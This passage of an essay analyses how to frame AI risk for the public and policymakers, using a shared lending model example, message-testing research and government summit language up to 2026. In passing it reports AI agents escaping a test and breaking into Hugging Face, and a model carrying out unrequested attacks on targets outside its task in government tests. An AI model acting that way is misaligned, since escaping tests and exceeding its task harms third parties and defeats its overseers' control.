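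Some protection against systemic risk may come from this kind of self-interest. If nine lenders wrongly refuse the same good borrowers, a tenth with a different model can win their business. The opportunity is limited because the tenth lender has to tell wrongly refused applicants from rightly refused ones. A different model also gives it little protection if the other nine stop lending on the same day and its borrowers' customers go bankrupt.

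The frame can't credibly ask a company to keep paying for a safeguard that mostly protects others, and promising an edge makes that request worse. An executive who does the sum will see that the promise is false, and one who believes it may abandon the safeguard when the edge disappears. For such measures, an advocate would do better to ask the company to support a rule that binds its rivals as well:

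"You and nine other lenders use the same credit model. Reviewing its refusals by hand would cost each of you more than it would save you, but you would all be better off if all ten of you did it. Will you tell the regulator you would accept a rule requiring it?"

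## Explaining how the risk arises versus stating the conclusion

Advocates who have chosen a frame still have to decide whether to state only the conclusion or also explain how the risk arises. Most research on this choice concerns bias, extinction, climate change or persuasion in general, so it applies only indirectly to systemic risk.

### The lending case, told twice

Until now, the lenders in the hypothetical case have used their shared model to decide who gets a loan. Suppose they also use it to judge the loans they already hold, which they can sell to investors. A conclusion-led message about the danger might read:

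"Many lenders rely on the same AI model, and one error in it could set off a financial crisis. The government should make those lenders pass a stress test."

A systems explanation might read:

"Ten lenders use the same AI model to predict which of their loans will go bad. One day the model wrongly marks thousands of sound loans to self-employed people as likely to go bad. All ten lenders try to sell those loans in the same week. There are far more sellers than buyers, so the price drops. The lenders paid for their loans mostly with borrowed money, and the lower price leaves them with too much debt for what their loans are now worth. They have to sell more loans to pay some of it back, and the price drops again."

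The first version gives readers little to check except who is speaking. The second makes several claims they can question. They might ask whether ten lenders share a model, or whether pension funds would buy the loans once prices fell. If the funds bought enough, prices would stop falling and there would be no crisis.

Readers may doubt the last step most, but arithmetic supports it. Suppose a lender holds loans worth 100, bought with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own, and must fund at least a tenth of its holdings with its own money. If the price of the loans falls by 2%, they are worth 98 and the lender's own money shrinks to 8, which is enough to support only 80 of loans. The lender then has to sell 18, almost a fifth of its loans, and the other nine lenders are in the same position.

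The first version is easier to repeat because it has about 30 words, while the second has about 100. But someone who repeats the first version can't answer a friend who asks why one error would cause a crisis. Few people will memorise the second version, though many could probably remember "they all sell at once" and work out some of the rest from that.

Only the first version includes a request. Someone who has followed the whole explanation may be alarmed and still not know that a stress test is possible, and research on fear appeals suggests that it is unwise to alarm people without telling them what can be done. An advocate can easily add the request to the explanation, but it is harder to know whether a message that already contains the request is better with the explanation or without it.

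### Explaining where bias comes from

The most extensive research covered here on explaining AI to the public is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues. The institute tested ways of explaining how AI that learns from an unequal society's data can repeat that society's biases. In three online surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, 7,867 American adults read one of 32 short messages, or nothing, and then answered questions. The institute also interviewed 100 people, the last in August 2024, and held six group discussions.

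The table gives the published effects, as percentage changes from the group that read nothing.

| What the message explained | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the data, design the system and interpret its results | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42 |
| The same, and people's biases get in along the way | AI doesn't need humans | −6.23 |
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | About −3 in both |
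| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | Biased AI causes harm (two measures) | +2.75 to +7.24 |
| AI "echoes" society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 |
| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 |
| AI "amplifies" bias | AI is unbiased | −3.99 |
| AI "amplifies" bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 |

These changes are small, and some may be due to chance. The +1.75 for the plain echo metaphor was not statistically significant. The +3.57 for amplification was marginal, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect that large between 5% and 10% of the time. One of the two results on human involvement and some of the results on data were also marginal.

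The number of tests is another reason for caution. With 32 messages and five sets of questions, the FrameWorks Institute could make at least 160 comparisons. If no message had any effect, about eight of these would still pass the usual 5% threshold. The institute published the effects that support its recommendations, so results for the less successful messages are mostly missing.

The echo metaphor did better when it mentioned power. The plain version attributed the problem to "a biased society", while the other described a society where a few people have most of the control. This fits the British findings that anger predicts action and that persuasive messages name someone responsible. However, the institute compared each version with the control group, not with each other, and with roughly 225 people per message, the difference between the two could be due to chance.

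An echo could also describe ten lenders repeating one model's mistake. It would explain why they all sell at once, but not why falling prices lead to more selling. Amplification is a closer comparison, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the screech builds. The institute didn't test that image.

The surveys also measured support for AI policies, concern about biased AI, and belief that society could reduce that bias. The published effect sizes don't cover any of these outcomes, so they are evidence that a short explanation can teach people something about AI, but not that it increases support for a policy.

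### A tool under human control

The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that "it isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five such definitions, and answered the questions again. Their understanding improved, but everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same questions twice.

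In the interviews and group discussions, participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might take over also seemed reassured to read in the definition that it isn't conscious. They began to talk about it as a technology that people can control. The institute welcomes this because it believes that "unrealized dystopian concerns" leave less room for concern about bias. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of such a trade-off in their experiments.

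The definition is accurate and useful for a credit-scoring model. The model finds patterns, and people choose its data and decide what to do with its scores. Someone who understands this can see that a supervisor could require a test, and so has a reason to think regulation would work.

The definition is a worse guide to the AI agents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which was equally dangerous whether or not they were conscious. People can lose control of things that aren't conscious, such as floods. The institute's participants took a claim about consciousness as a claim about control, and the institute counted this as progress.

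The fieldwork was finished by August 2024 and the advice came out in March 2026, before the break-in, so the advice could not reflect it. The reassurance was meant to get people talking about bias, and it did. An advocate who repeated it now in a message about AI agents would be misleading people.

Even for ordinary models, "humans are in control" can be false of the whole system when it is true of each part. Every lender in the example employs people who can switch off its copy of the model, but those people can't stop the other nine lenders from selling. A more accurate message would be: "People decide where to use AI, and they can set rules for it. But it can do things nobody intended, especially when many systems act at once."

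The FrameWorks Institute itself also warns that people may take "not conscious" to mean "objective", because they assume a machine has no human prejudices. It therefore advises advocates to explain human involvement and biased data as well. It found that a definition alone did not seem to teach people that AI can be biased.

### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers evidence on a much longer explanation. It surveyed people who came to hear Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superintelligent AI. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on that danger. At Harvard University on 11 March 2026, he spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes drawing out the arguments and raising objections,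 and the audience asked questions for another 13.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Both surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger than it was, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them.

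People who said they had known little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so someone who had just changed their mind might have concluded that they couldn't have known much before.

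The Harvard audience was unusually worried before the talk. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5%. The audience started at about ten times that, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the average rise is too high.

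The event at least shows that an hour of argument, including objections, didn't put this audience off. It doesn't show that the explanation persuaded them, because they also heard the conclusion repeatedly, starting with the book's title. A better test would be to give half the audience the talk and the other half only a short statement of its conclusion.

### Leaving the conclusion out

Advocates sometimes hold back their conclusion, hoping people will be more committed to one they reach themselves. Hovland and Mandell tested this in 1952 with two versions of a talk about devaluing the currency. In one, the speaker stated the conclusion, and in the other, the audience had to draw it. More people changed their minds when the speaker stated it.

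Later experiments had similar results. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises O'Keefe's reviews of this research. Across 17 studies, messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive than those that left it out, with a correlation of 0.10. If half of all readers are persuaded, that means about 55% of those who see the conclusion and 45% of those who don't. There was no sign that the benefit depended on people's education or on whether they agreed beforehand. Across 18 studies, more specific recommendations were also more persuasive than vaguer ones, by about the same amount.

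Advertising seems to be an exception. According to *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness In Advertising* (2010), an earlier review found no benefit from stating the conclusion in ads, perhaps because everyone knows the conclusion is to buy the product. But readers who follow the chain of selling and falling prices are unlikely to think of a stress test for shared credit models by themselves, so an advocate who wants one should ask for it.

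Both versions of each message in these studies contained the arguments, so the studies don't show that a conclusion works better than an explanation. A different set of 18 studies comes closer to testing this, because it varied how fully a message set out its reasons. The fuller messages were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.14, or about 57% persuaded compared with 43%. This result favours showing the reasoning as well as stating the conclusion, although the reasons in these messages were premises and evidence, which are not quite the same as a chain of causes.

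These averages are still a poor guide to any particular message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face. For each choice they calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. The interval for stating the conclusion runs from −0.19 to 0.37, so in the next campaign the version with the conclusion could lose 40% to 60% or win 68% to 32%.

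For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included effects in both directions. One of the two exceptions was the amount of evidence in a message, where more evidence helped, with a correlation of about 0.23 and an interval entirely above zero. An advocate who can document how many lenders share a model therefore has a better reason to include that fact than to worry about where to put the conclusion.

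### Answering the other side

An explanation can also include arguments against the speaker's proposal. Researchers call a message two-sided if it discusses opposing arguments and one-sided if it ignores them. Across 107 studies, the average difference in persuasiveness between the two was almost zero.

That average combines two opposite effects. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports that messages refuting the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages in 42 studies, with a correlation of 0.08, while messages that only mentioned the opposing arguments were less persuasive than one-sided ones in the other 65, with a correlation of −0.05. So saying only "Some people say a stress test would slow down lending" would probably hurt the case for the test. It would be better to add, "But the test uses simulated data, so no borrower has to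 wait for it."

Two-sided messages may also help people resist later opposition. *The Communication*, a textbook chapter, describes early experiments in which listeners who had heard a two-sided programme resisted later propaganda for the other side better than those who had heard a one-sided programme. When no opposing propaganda followed, the one-sided programme worked better on listeners who already agreed. AI companies and their political committees are likely to answer any serious proposal, so advocates should usually prepare for their audience to hear the other side.

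### Whether understanding changes opinions

*Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (Fernbach et al., 2013) reports an experiment suggesting that people's views on a policy become more moderate when they explain in detail how it would work. In trying to explain, many participants discovered that they understood less than they had thought. Listing reasons for their views did not make them more moderate.

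Other researchers have failed to reproduce the change in views. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three replications with 1,054 people in total. Participants felt they understood a policy less after trying to explain it, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate. FORRT, which records replications, lists another failure, in which Walker and colleagues found that people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy. The title of Humiston and Rand's *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (2023) indicates that exposing people's ignorance may even make them harder to persuade.

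An advocate therefore shouldn't expect to win over an opponent by asking, "Can you explain how the market would correct this?" But people in these experiments had to produce an explanation, whereas the lending message provides one, which teaches people something instead of exposing what they don't know.

Ranney and Clark's 2016 research on climate change is more relevant. They gave people a short text on how greenhouse gases trap heat, which few could describe beforehand. Readers understood the mechanism better afterwards and became more willing to accept that humans are warming the planet. This is encouraging for the lending case, where few people know why falling prices can force lenders to sell. But accepting that a danger exists is different from supporting a law against it. Climate change was also already familiar, whereas readers of the lending message would have to learn about the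 danger and its cause at the same time.

### What an explanation costs

Explaining how a risk arises takes more of the reader's attention than stating the conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people see each version of the lending message, and 600 finish the short version, which states the conclusion, while 300 finish the long one, which explains it. If the short version persuades 5% of those who finish it, it gains 30 supporters. To match that, the long version has to persuade 10% of those who finish it, twice the rate of the short one. An advantage like 57% over 43%, which is a rate about 1.3 times as high, would fall well short.

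The experiments tend to hide how much time an explanation takes. The FrameWorks Institute kept each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds, longer than most people would spend on a leaflet. Time is much less of a problem when the audience has already set it aside, as the Harvard audience did, or the parliamentarians whom García Martínez briefed. Explanations are therefore better suited to briefings and long articles than to posters.

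An advocate may also worry that a direct request leaves people less free to make up their own minds. It is better to keep the request and tell people plainly that they can say no, since the studies of stated conclusions suggest that hiding it is a mistake. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that adding a phrase such as "but you are free" to a message made it more persuasive across 42 studies, with a correlation of about 0.18 and a prediction interval almost entirely above zero. For example, the lending message could end, "Please ask your representative to vote for the stress test, but it's your decision."

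Conveying urgency while being honest about uncertainty is harder. The lending explanation has five main steps: the same model, the same error, simultaneous selling, falling prices and further selling. A reader who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the steps before it, should put the chance of all five at 0.8^5, or about 33%. Readers of the conclusion-led version learn only that an error "could" cause a crisis, which is true whether the chance is 33% or one in a million.

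Some doubts are reasons to act, so advocates can include them even though an unanswered doubt could work like an unrefuted opposing argument. For example, "Nobody knows how many lenders share this model" supports a stress test that would require the supervisor to find out. Doubts about whether falling prices would force lenders to sell also support a stress test, which is meant to answer that question.

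Longer explanations can also make people surer than the evidence allows. At Harvard, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. It might equally mean that an hour with one side's best speaker, even with Kestin raising objections, made a very uncertain question feel settled.

The last drawback is that people may follow the explanation and reach a different conclusion from the one intended. When the FrameWorks Institute used the amplification metaphor in interviews, participants suggested more government regulation, but also better training for programmers, media literacy for the public, and notices on AI that uses biased information. Readers of the lending explanation could just as reasonably ask for limits on lenders' borrowing, or for a rule that no more than three lenders may use the same model.

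An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute warns against tracing AI risk as a single chain that starts with a model. After Hurricane Katrina, it notes, the emphasis on a broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the harm. Similarly, a stress test might catch a faulty lending model before it sets off a spiral of selling, but heavily indebted lenders could still start the same spiral after any other bad news. An advocate who starts the story with the model makes fixing the model look like a more complete remedy than it is.

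Explaining how a risk arises can point to alternative remedies. This is the best reason to explain the mechanism to a supervisor who still has to choose a remedy, though a campaign with one bill to pass may see the alternatives as a distraction.

Explaining how a risk arises also makes mistakes in the reasoning easier to spot. One of the FrameWorks Institute's recommended examples describes a health insurer's AI that labels patients high-risk because they have spent little on care, and then excludes them from extra care. A careful reader will wonder why the highest-risk patients would get less care. The insurer might be trying to save money, but the example doesn't explain that. According to *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, many studies have found that the quality of an argument matters more when people examine it closely. A campaign that explains its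 reasoning should first show it to someone motivated to find flaws in it.

### Conclusion first, mechanism second

A common compromise is to open with the conclusion and follow it with a short version of the mechanism:

"Lenders that share one AI model should have to pass a stress test, because one error in it could set off a financial crisis. If the model wrongly marks sound loans as bad, every lender will try to sell them in the same week. Prices will fall, and lenders that have borrowed heavily will have to sell even more."

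This version is about 60 words, much shorter than the full explanation, and it puts the request in the first sentence so that people who stop there have still read it. It also gives both a conclusion and the reasons for it, and each helps a little on average.

There is much less evidence for the order itself. None of the 30 choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed was whether to put the conclusion before or after the mechanism. Campaigners have used different orders. García Martínez showed lawmakers who else agreed with her conclusion before she explained the reasons for it, while the Engagious script leaves its proposed rules until the end. Neither campaign compared the two orders using the same message.

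Opening with the demand could put off people who dislike regulation, because they may read the rest looking for faults. O'Keefe's reviews found that stating a conclusion helped with opponents as much as with supporters. But the studies they covered varied whether the conclusion appeared, not where, so they don't settle whether opening with it puts opponents off. With an executive or a sceptical lawmaker, it may be safer to open with a question they would want answered anyway, such as "Do you know how many other lenders use this model?"

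The compromise also has drawbacks. Its shortened mechanism doesn't explain why falling prices force indebted lenders to sell, which is the step readers are most likely to doubt. Readers who already agree with the first sentence may never read the second. Their support would then depend on trust in the speaker, as it would after the two-sentence version, and an opponent's reply could undo it just as easily.

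A direct test would randomly assign people to read the conclusion alone, the mechanism alone, or both in one of the two orders, and let them stop reading whenever they liked. Researchers would then ask them why the lenders had to sell a second time, show them an opponent's reply, and offer them a petition to sign. If support is around 50%, detecting a 5-point difference between two versions would take about 1,570 people per version, or nearly 6,300 in total. The results would matter most for leaflets, articles and emails, because someone who hears the conclusion first in a meeting can ask for the reasons.

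## How governments and advocates have framed AI governance since 2017

Governments and campaigners chose their frames for AI governance long before researchers began testing them. Their tweets, declarations and strategy papers show which frames they chose and when, but not whether different ones would have worked better.

### What Congress and the public tweeted

To study the United States from January 2017 to December 2019, Schiff collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, then searched them for words associated with three frames. The innovation frame, about economic benefits, included words such as "growth", "invest" and "productivity". The competition frame, about rivalry between countries, included words such as "China", "arms race" and "national security". The ethics frame included words such as "bias", "privacy",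 "safe" and "harm". A tweet could count towards more than one frame.

Schiff then tested whether members of Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The bottom row of the table shows how much more they tweeted when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation.

| | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the public's AI tweets | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Share of Congress's AI tweets | 28% | 28% | 13% |
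| Increase in Congress's tweets when the public tweeted more | 13% | 20% | 4% |

Only the innovation result was statistically significant, so Schiff concluded that the public influences policymakers' attention to AI only when it discusses growth and innovation. That would discourage anyone hoping to reach Congress through public concern about harm. But the public may have had just as much influence when it discussed ethics, because the gap between the two effects is only about 0.2 tweets a week, with a margin of error of about 0.5 by a rough calculation from the published p-values. In a sample that Schiff checked by hand, his word list also missed 30% of the public's ethics tweets but only 5% of its innovation tweets, and errors like these tend to make a real relationship look weaker.

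The relationship appeared within the same week and faded when Schiff looked only at the public's tweets from earlier weeks, so a news story could have prompted both the public and Congress to tweet. In a second model, however, the public's earlier tweets explained 9–10% of the variation in Congress's tweets, while Congress's earlier tweets explained almost none of the variation in the public's. Schiff warns against reading the results as cause and effect. Tweets also measure only attention, since a member of Congress can tweet about AI without wanting a law on it.

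The ethics frame grew quickly in Congress, although the public used it little. It appeared in almost none of Congress's AI tweets in early 2017 and in about half by the end of 2019, overtaking the innovation frame. The competition frame rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. Over the same period, the ethics share of the public's tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Academics and campaign groups may have raised the subject with Congress directly, and members were evidently willing to talk about harm.

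None of Schiff's frames exactly matches the advantage frame. Tweets that combined ethics with innovation or competition come closer, but Schiff found few of them and little sign that they were becoming more common. The European Commission did use the advantage frame in ethics guidelines from 2019, which Schiff quotes, presenting trustworthy AI as a "competitive advantage" for companies and EU countries.

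### From safety to action to impact

In November 2023, governments from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the AI Safety Summit. They agreed a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It frames AI as both an opportunity and a risk, opening with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and only later warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes the aim in a one-line introduction as unlocking AI's benefits "by ensuring it remains safe".

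The governments at Bletchley were most concerned about people misusing a powerful model or losing control of it, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The risk from ten lenders sharing an ordinary credit model would have fit only in their declaration's more general paragraph on fairness, accountability and other everyday problems.

A follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 put innovation and inclusion beside safety in the title of its declaration. France hosted the next summit, in February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. Its statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, is about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reports that the British government thought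 the statement lacked "practical clarity".

India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. The summit's declaration begins with a principle of welfare and happiness for all and the need to share AI's benefits (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). One of its seven themes is "secure and trusted AI", and the others include economic growth, science and human capital (The Free Press Journal, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The declaration was endorsed by 88 countries and international organisations (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), including the United States and China. But it is not binding, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

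The number of endorsements grew as the warnings weakened. Gentler language may have helped, but the hosts also invited different governments, and a declaration without obligations is easy to endorse. The United States didn't consistently favor milder language, since it accepted the warning at Bletchley, refused the milder text in Paris, and accepted another mild one in New Delhi.

The summits mostly changed how governments described AI itself. Governments first described it as a technology with great benefits and catastrophic risks, and later as one whose benefits everyone should share. The later description is more favourable to AI, but it does not present governance as a competitive advantage.

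### A new name for the same institute

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), said that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

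On the same day, Kyle gave Parliament a different emphasis. He began with the government's plan to make Britain a centre of AI innovation and create prosperity, and continued, "None of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This comes closer to an advantage frame than anything in the three summit declarations, because it makes controlling risk a condition of economic success. His department's press release (DSIT, 2025) also linked security to growth in its title.

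Kyle's two explanations are compatible, but other official statements are harder to reconcile. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quotes him as promising that the institute's work "won't change". According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would set up a new team on criminal misuse. People who had relied on the institute to study AI's wider effects on society could reasonably ask which statement to believe.

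In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory, which it read as a turn towards using advanced AI for defence and national security. It argued that such uses carry their own security risks because the models are vulnerable to cyber attack.

The word "security" also suits some risks better than others because it suggests an attacker. The lending case doesn't have one. Ten lenders that share a credit model can all refuse the same borrower without anyone misusing the model. An official whose job is to stop criminals and hostile states could do it well and never ask how many lenders bought the same model.

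### Why the emphasis changed

Elections explain the American position better than they explain other governments' positions. The United States joined the Bletchley declaration under Joe Biden and refused to sign in Paris three weeks after Donald Trump took office. Britain also changed government in July 2024, between Bletchley and the renaming of its AI Safety Institute. But Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi led France and India throughout, and governments had added innovation to the title of the Seoul declaration before either the British or the American election.

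Commercial interest may also explain the change in language. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reports that Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as part of the rebranding. His department wanted more such agreements to raise productivity and growth, so the government was seeking deals with AI companies when it changed its language. That doesn't establish that the companies asked for the change, and a government that wanted growth for its voters' sake would have sought those deals anyway.

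The public doesn't seem to have changed its mind, since large majorities in American and British polls still want more regulation. Somebody may have persuaded officials in private, but confirming that would require meeting records or drafts.

Part of the change may reflect who hosted the summits. Each host had its own reasons for choosing a theme, and a country that wants a larger share of AI's benefits will naturally talk about sharing them. If Britain had hosted all the summits, the language might have changed less.

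### Advantage as a race

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, an action plan that presents AI as a contest between countries. The plan treats much existing regulation as an obstacle to American dominance. It appeals to national advantage, but it ties that advantage to building AI faster and presents governance mostly as a hindrance.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. Some of this damage could occur even without a race, because people act on what they think their rivals are doing.

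Suppose a country is deciding whether to test its most powerful models before release. Testing would reduce its expected harm from accidents by 4 units. The country would lose nothing by testing if its rival also tested, but it would lose 10 units if the rival skipped the tests and took the lead. If the country thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival will skip them, the expected loss is 3 units and testing is worthwhile. If a speech about the race raises this estimate to 50%, the expected loss rises to 5 units and the country stops testing. The rival hasn't changed its plans, but it may do so when it hears the speech or sees the tests stop.

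The objection applies to some appeals to national advantage more than others. A country that advertises its stress test to foreign investors has no reason to rush the test, since a careless one would be less useful to them. The danger comes from defining advantage as being first, because time spent on testing then looks like lost time.

Advocates who use security and competition arguments reply that such arguments reach governments that ignore other warnings. *Winning the Race* gives them some support, because it suggests that a president who dislikes the term "safety" may still fund much of that work under another name. It recommends that federal agencies evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, and that the government fund research into understanding and controlling AI systems.

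The British institute also supports their case, because it continued to research loss of control under its new name by testing models for dangerous behaviour. In September 2026 it reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

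But that reply depends on the claim that arguments about harm don't get governments' attention, and there is little evidence for it. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, American state legislators' offices engaged with emails that framed AI in ethical terms as often as with those that framed it in economic terms. Congress's attention to ethics also grew faster than its attention to competition before 2020. The claim may be true of some governments at some times, such as the Trump administration in 2025, without being true of lawmakers in general.

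### The calls to slow down in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some AI developers publicly called for a slower pace. On 12 September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). A letter by employees used similar wording in its title, *Pacing the Frontier*.

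Someone who wants to "pace" frontier AI development is asking for less than someone who wants to "pause" it or "shut it down". The word implies that development will continue, so it is easier for an executive to say and harder for an opponent to dismiss as hostility to technology. It is also vaguer, since one person may mean a month for extra tests and another a delay of several years.

Coordination is an answer to the race problem because a company that slows down along with its rivals keeps its place. Readers also have reason to be suspicious of it, because an agreed pace could protect the companies already ahead. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators first is some evidence against that suspicion, since the company bears the inconvenience whether or not anyone else slows down, but it could also gain customers' trust.

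Trump at first rejected guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. But on 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies will police themselves, and the accord has no legal force. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Four days earlier, the United States had announced both a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a further dialogue between the two governments.

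Supporters of the race objection can point out that an administration committed to winning accepted only safeguards it could not enforce. Those who defend security arguments can answer that it accepted outside auditors and a channel to its main rival, which few would have expected from *Winning the Race*. The channel is evidence against the idea that race language rules out cooperation. But these events followed a serious break-in, which may have mattered more than any frame. The decisions of one government that autumn also can't show what would have happened if officials had spent the previous year talking about harm.

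The Bank of England, by contrast, presented the AI scenario in its 2027 resilience test as protection for the financial system. It did not describe a race to win or mention extinction in the published accounts cited here. A supervisor whose job already includes preventing financial crises may not need either argument.

### Whether to lead with extinction

Advocates who fear that AI will kill everyone disagree about whether to open with that warning. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to lead with concrete harms, such as those to jobs and children, because the extinction message did worst in their test and supporters could later broaden any rules the campaigns win. The founder who wrote *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* takes a similar view, and neither denies that the risk is real.

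The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its 2024 communications strategy gives three reasons for saying so bluntly. First, many other groups already take the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but offer the public a "watered-down version". Second, audiences are tired of political speech and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, lawmakers who hear only about smaller harms have no reason to support a shutdown, so they need to hear the full argument.

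MIRI fears that softer messages will lead to laws that are too weak. Lawmakers usually build coalitions through compromise, and MIRI expects this to weaken most AI legislation until it no longer works. It thinks lawmakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned AI more intelligent than humans would kill everyone, including their own children. As a smaller step in the meantime, it asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch" so that they can halt development if they later decide to.

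The tests with the public don't settle this dispute, because MIRI mainly wants to reach policymakers and their staff, and ControlAI won endorsements from some lawmakers by talking about extinction. MIRI also accepts that people may ignore it or stop inviting it in the short term. Evidence that fewer people respond to its message would therefore not change its mind unless those who do respond are also the wrong audience.

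The two sides' underlying disagreement is about what a modest law leads to. If it creates testers, reporting duties and a regulator that lawmakers can later strengthen, starting with harms the public already worries about makes sense even for someone who mainly fears extinction. If it instead lets lawmakers feel they have dealt with AI, it could delay the law MIRI wants. Britain's Online Safety Act supports the first possibility, because it grew out of concern about children on social media and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But extending an online safety law to another product is a much smaller step than going from age limits to a worldwide halt.

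*How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, recommends something in between. It advises people to begin with shared values, such as wanting cars and medicines to work safely, and to listen to the other person's worries before offering their own. It then suggests pointing to real incidents and explaining that future systems will be more capable. The guide recommends mentioning extinction, and prefers the term "human extinction" to the jargon "existential risk". It also advises people to admit uncertainty and offer some hope, because a frightened listener without hope may give up.

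Its examples of hope can go out of date quickly. One example is that the US AI Safety Institute tests major models before release, but the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025, as Britain had already done with its own institute. A listener who looked it up might wonder what else in the message was out of date.

PauseAI organised its London march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and the organisers say each side supplied about half of the marchers. This suggests that groups campaigning on different harms can form coalitions, but it also means that PauseAI's own message drew closer to 150 people than 300.

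### A climate model for AI messages

A communications specialist with more than ten years' experience in climate work has proposed a shared body to do the testing. It would be modelled on Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies what different groups of people value and whom they trust. The charity sorts the British public into seven groups by their core values, originally based on a survey of 10,385 people. It gives away the resulting advice and trains people to use it. Because the charity stays out of party politics, organisations that would not take advice from a campaign group can use its work.

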